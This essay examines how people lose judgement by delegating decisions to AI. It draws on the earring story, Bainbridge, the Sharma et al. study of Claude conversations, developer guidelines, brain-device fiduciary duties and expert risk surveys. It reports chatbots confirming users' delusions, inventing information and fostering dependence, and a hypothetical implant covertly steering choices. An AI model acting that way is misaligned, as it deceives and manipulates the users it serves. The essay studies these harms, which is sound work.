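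Relearning also depends on how often a person gets to try. Bainbridge writes that knowledge of how to run a process develops only when people use it and see the results. Suppose it takes ten attempts to become competent again. A man who cooks every evening could make them in ten days, but if he changes jobs every four years, choosing a job ten times would take him forty years. He could also learn from friends' experience and from smaller decisions, but the abilities that matter most to running his life might well be the slowest to return.

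### Wearing the earring two days a week

It would be better not to lose the abilities at all. That is the appeal of gjm11's plan, from the comments on Scott's story, to wear the earring only a day or two a week and take a month off after any implausible advice. Bainbridge similarly suggested that operators in industrial plants control the process by hand for a short time each shift. Some operators apparently wanted to, since managers at one plant had to be present at night to stop them from switching to manual.

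Part-time use of an AI might not be enough to preserve a skill. After the AI arrived at the Polish clinics, it was on for 53 percent of examinations, so the doctors still got plenty of practice without it, but their unassisted detection fell. If the AI was the cause, people can carry a passive habit from assisted days into unassisted ones. gjm11 would spend at least five days a week without the earring, which should give better protection, but nobody has tested how many days are enough.

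What the wearer does on the days without the earring also matters. If she knows it will be back on Saturday, she can put off every difficult decision until then. She would spend most of her week without it but practise only on easy decisions, such as what to eat for breakfast. The Polish schedule made this harder because the AI days were random, so doctors couldn't easily save difficult patients for them. She could roll a die each morning to decide whether to wear the earring, and make some important decisions herself whatever the result.

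The rule about implausible advice has a different weakness. Bainbridge argued that if a computer makes the decisions because human judgement isn't good enough, a person can't reliably tell which decisions to accept. Advice from a much better judge will sometimes look senseless to the person receiving it. Suppose the earring gives 400 recommendations a day and only one in a thousand looks senseless. The wearer would get one after an average of two and a half days, and would then have to do without the earring for a month. She would soon be tempted to relax the rule. She might also stop noticing strange advice, or invent reasons for it, as some people did when EMS moved their elbows pointlessly.

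The month off may be the most useful part of the plan, even if the earring was right. The wearer would live without help long enough to find out whether she still could, and she would have little to relearn the first time. It would be better to schedule the month in advance than to wait for bad advice, because if the earring always sounded sensible, she would never take the month off.

Another commenter, Douglas Scheinberg, could imagine wanting to ask the earring what to do, but not wanting it to tell him everything all the time. The wearer would then decide when she needed help, but people may ask too readily if asking is easy. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, people requested help more often when it cost them less, and those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available.

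The research on learners suggests changing what she asks the earring for, as well as how often she asks. She could ask it which facts she had overlooked, then make the choice herself. She would lose some of the benefit of its better judgement but get practice even on days when she wore it.

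## How people hand decisions to AI systems today, and what developers tell those systems to do

People who use chatbots already choose how much of a decision to hand over. Some ask for a fact and then make up their own minds, while others ask what to text a boyfriend, send the answer word for word and come back for the next one. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure how often such conversations could leave people less able to run their own lives, using 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

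### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a property developer wants to clear a forest and the council asks residents for comments. An AI could convince a resident that the forest is scrubland. It could pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or she could let the AI write her comment, which might not express her own beliefs and values.

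Delegation doesn't count as harm under this definition. If an AI writes exactly what a person would have wanted to say, she has lost nothing. Losing a skill doesn't necessarily count either, so someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars once she has GPS is no less empowered. Raz could accept most of this. Mill would object that a person could let an AI run her whole life without counting as harmed, provided its choices matched her values.

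A transcript rarely reveals a person's values, so the team mostly measured the potential for harm. They compare this potential to a doctor's power to mislead a patient, which exists whether or not he uses it. He has that power because he controls both her treatment and much of what she knows about her illness. The team then looked separately for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say she regretted sending a message.

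| | What counted as severe potential | Share of conversations with severe potential | Share with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

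These rates are low, but people have a very large number of chatbot conversations. If there were 100 million a day and the rates held for all of them, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs.

The rates also vary widely by subject. About 40 percent of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1 percent of those showed moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. People are therefore most likely to hand over their judgement on questions where Raz's account gives them the least reason to, because nobody can easily check whether the AI has a good record.

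### What the users asked for

To protect users' privacy, the team read AI-written summaries, which illustrate how people talked without quoting them exactly. In one group of conversations, people asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. Claude supplied the wording, emojis and timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. In another group, people consulted Claude before doing almost anything, including asking whether to shower or eat first.

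Users nearly always asked for the verdict or the script and then accepted it, so hardly any of this resembles a machine taking over. They pushed back more often about actions than about beliefs or moral judgements, perhaps because it is easier to notice that a text message sounds wrong. Conversations about beliefs tended to escalate as the user built on each confirmation, but those about values and actions usually stayed at the same level. People came back with more decisions but not bigger ones, at least within a single conversation.

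About a quarter of the conversations with marked dependence came from people who had no working support from family, friends or professionals. These people may have nobody to ask except Claude. Sharma and colleagues accept that a person in an acute crisis needs safety and practical help more than practice in making decisions.

### Regret and approval

In around 50 cases that the team summarised together, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and regretted it. Some felt the message hadn't really come from them, or that they should have trusted their own intuition. Several had damaged a relationship. These people could still withdraw because they could tell something had gone wrong, nothing prevented them from stopping, and they remembered what their own judgement had told them.

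Regret was much rarer among people who had come to believe something false. Some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators after Claude agreed with their theories, and most of them kept believing those theories. A person who regrets a message can compare it with what she would have written, but someone with a false belief has no such comparison because she also uses the belief to judge the conversation that produced it.

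The team also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got better ratings than average. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values, but above average when there were signs that someone had adopted a false belief.

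The ratings are good evidence that users' approval at the time is a poor test of whether delegation is going well. They don't prove that people like being disempowered, because few users rate anything and those who do may be unusual. Users also rated whole conversations, so someone could have enjoyed the warmth and disliked the advice. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the decision back to them.

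Among the rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had just released new models, but the rise took months, which suggests the release wasn't the only cause. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or people may have rated fewer technical conversations as the models made fewer simple errors, leaving a larger share of personal ones.

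### What transcripts can't show

Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation separately. If a woman asked Claude about her marriage in December, they could not tell whether she ignored the answer, followed it and was glad, or followed it and regretted it in March, unless she said so in the same conversation. They therefore think their figures for actual harm are probably too low.

Errors in classification could push the figures the other way. The Claude models that sorted the conversations gave ratings within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. But the scale had only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so an error of one level could mean rating a mild case as moderate. Rare events are also easy to overcount. If the models wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of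 the reported rate for beliefs. The search for people who treated Claude as a master also picked up role-play and users who wanted Claude to call *them* master.

Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which gave them access to conversations that outsiders can't see. They published their prompts so that other companies could repeat the work. Until one does, the rates apply only to Claude during one week of December.

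### What developers ask of their models

Companies write down how they want a chatbot to behave, and they train it partly on which answers people prefer. Both influence how it responds when someone asks it to give them orders.

Anthropic now guides Claude with a long document it calls Claude's constitution, published in January 2026. It asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, including decisions Claude wouldn't make itself, and to care about their long-term wellbeing. If someone wants to do something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards letting them choose. Claude shouldn't flatter people or try to make them rely on it. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, as a shopkeeper might if they want a working website but have no wish to learn programming.

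In its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to steer users towards any agenda of the model's own. If a request seems to go against a user's interests, the model should push back politely and then respect the user's final decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section, "Respect real-world ties", to discourage the model from isolating people or encouraging them to rely on it emotionally. Users and app developers can't switch this section off.

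The two companies agree on most of this, but they approach dependence differently. OpenAI's section is mainly about loneliness and emotional attachment. Suppose a man has close family and friends and no emotional attachment to a chatbot, but lets it choose all his jobs. OpenAI's section has little bearing on him, while Anthropic's question about reliance clearly applies.

Anthropic's test has the same weakness as Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts of autonomy, because years of advice could change what a person approves of. A chatbot would also struggle to apply the test, since it often knows only what the user has typed that day. It can ask whether the user is happy to rely on it, but the people with the strongest false beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' study would presumably have said yes.

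Training can also reward behaviour that conflicts with a developer's written guidance. Developers often decide which behaviour to reinforce by using a preference model, a program that predicts which of several answers people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over someone's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as likely to take over the person's judgement as answers picked at random. The preference model therefore neither encouraged nor discouraged making people's decisions for them.

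For this test, the team counted a direct answer to a moral question as taking over. It didn't count refusals, answers that sent the user back to her own values, or requests for her consent. This is a strict standard. If a woman asks whether she was wrong to miss her sister's wedding, "Yes, I think so, and here is why" could help her more than a question about what weddings mean to her. It also gives her reasons she can disagree with, which a refusal doesn't.

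### "Make every decision for me from now on"

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she is tired of choosing and wants it to make all her decisions from now on. She starts by asking what to have for lunch, whether to take a job in another city, and whether to leave her boyfriend.

Her question about lunch is easy because the decision is hers to delegate, and neither company wants its model to lecture people about autonomy when they ask what to eat.

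For the job, the model can give her the recommendation she wants, along with the main reason for it and what would change it. If it recommends the job because the pay is better, she can notice that it didn't account for her ill mother, who lives nearby. Checking this takes her a minute and lets her catch the kind of mistake that worried Milli and colleagues, in which a machine's model of a person leaves out something that person cares about.

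The model should be much more careful about the boyfriend, because it has only her side of the story, probably told on a bad day. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude sometimes called a partner toxic or narcissistic and told the user to leave. Unless she describes violence or threats, the model would do better to acknowledge how little information it has and help her work out what she wants from him.

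Her request to hand over everything "from now on" is harder, because respecting her choices would mean respecting her choice to stop making them. The model can agree without binding her, because she can close the app whenever she likes, unlike someone under the kind of slave contract Mill discussed. But her reasons matter. If her father died last week and she can't face planning meals, she would probably still approve of the arrangement in a year. If she says she can no longer think for herself, she may already be losing the ability she would need to stop.

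A sensible reply would be to take over the small decisions, give recommendations on the large ones but leave the final choice to her, and suggest reviewing the arrangement together in two weeks. She should put the date in her own calendar, because the chatbot might not remember it or be able to contact her. Sharma and colleagues' classifier might still mark the conversation as moderate or severe, because she would be delegating a lot. A flat refusal would score better, but she might then switch to another company's chatbot that agreed to everything.

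She also has some protection that doesn't depend on either company's written rules. She has to copy the chatbot's draft into her phone before sending it, and she might reread it and change her mind. An AI agent with access to her accounts could remove that step, much as Human Operator lets Claude choose a hand movement and then produces it with an electric current.

### A duty of loyalty for AI in the brain

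A device that reads and stimulates the brain could remove even more of these chances to reconsider. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) worry about AI models trained on large collections of brain recordings, which companies could connect to implants or headsets. Such a model might detect that a paralysed man is preparing to reach for a cup and help a robotic arm move smoothly. With the same access, it could nudge him towards one brand of drink before he was aware of choosing. He would have no way to see how it had interpreted his brain signals.

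The law already deals with relationships in which one person has this sort of power over another. Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, who must act for the benefit of the person who depends on them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI in brain devices should owe its user legally enforceable duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. They want developers to build these duties into the software through suitable training and what they call a guardian model, with support from legislation and oversight bodies.

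The technology is still far from needing all of this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts, and that consumer headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress. But some sleep headbands already monitor brain activity and respond with sound, so devices that both read and influence the brain are now used outside hospitals.

A duty of loyalty would clearly forbid the nudge towards a brand of drink. It would also go further than privacy law, which mainly controls who sees the data. It would protect people much less from a device like the earring, which could be perfectly loyal in this sense and still leave its wearer with hardly any neocortex.

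The duty of loyalty also becomes unclear once the device can change what its user wants. A lawyer can ask her client what he wants and then pursue it. But if an implant has made Victor, the imaginary pianist, indifferent to music, the duty doesn't settle whether the device should serve his earlier wishes or his present ones. A guardian model wouldn't solve this by itself, because someone would have to tell it which wishes to protect.

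English courts presume that a solicitor improperly influenced a client who made him a large gift, unless he can show that she decided freely, usually after independent advice. Lawmakers could apply a similar presumption to a user's wish to keep a brain device. The company that controls the device would have to show that the user had talked to someone who didn't work for the company, preferably with the stimulation turned down if that was safe. This safeguard would still fail if the user couldn't safely be without the device, or if the independent adviser wore the same kind.

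### How experts rate the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people who delegate key decisions to AI and become disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life, or "cognitively enfeebled". This description fits the earring's wearers fairly well.

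The experts didn't place loss of agency among the five most severe risks, which included dangerous AI capabilities and the concentration of power. But they gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies made pragmatic efforts to reduce them. They put only five risks above 10 percent, and loss of agency wasn't one of them, so its figure falls between 5 and 10 percent.

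That still seems very high for five years. A catastrophe meant something like more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk may worry about it more than other people, and that experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

The scale also fits this risk badly. It covered ten kinds of harm, including injury, financial loss and violations of rights, but had no category for people who are healthy and prosperous but no longer run their own lives. If everyone on earth wore an earring and was delighted with it, an expert who followed the scale closely might struggle to record any harm. The experts may have been thinking of different harms, such as suicides among people who depend on chatbots, which one of them mentioned, or whole societies that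 can no longer switch off the systems they rely on.

They also disagreed about who should act. One expert held users primarily responsible and wanted them to learn to think critically when they delegate. Another blamed the developers of general-purpose AI, who decide how much choice a system leaves to people before anyone uses it. The second view seems more realistic for someone who gets hundreds of recommendations a day.

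### What large companies disclose

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) then checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge the same 24 risks. They searched 539 documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and another 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Of the largest 100, 41 acknowledged that AI could discriminate against people. Only four acknowledged loss of human agency, all in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications.

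None of the 100 smaller companies mentioned it, which is why the team's estimate for the largest 1,000 is only 0.4 percent. With that sample size, the true figure could be as high as about 3 percent. The experts had rated the responsibility of companies that deploy AI to address this risk at 4.2 out of 5 on average, so the gap between what specialists expect and what companies disclose is wide.

This tells us little about what the companies do. A bank might require a person to review every loan its software rejects without describing this as protecting human agency. Another company might mention the risk in its annual report and do nothing about it. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure to reduce AI risks. They rarely explained which risk a measure was for, so Saeri and colleagues couldn't work out how many were trying to protect human agency.

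The sample also left out OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly traded. Their chatbots receive many of these requests, and both companies have recognised the problem by publishing instructions about dependence. But neither company's instructions require it to check whether people who have delegated their decisions for a year can still make decisions themselves.
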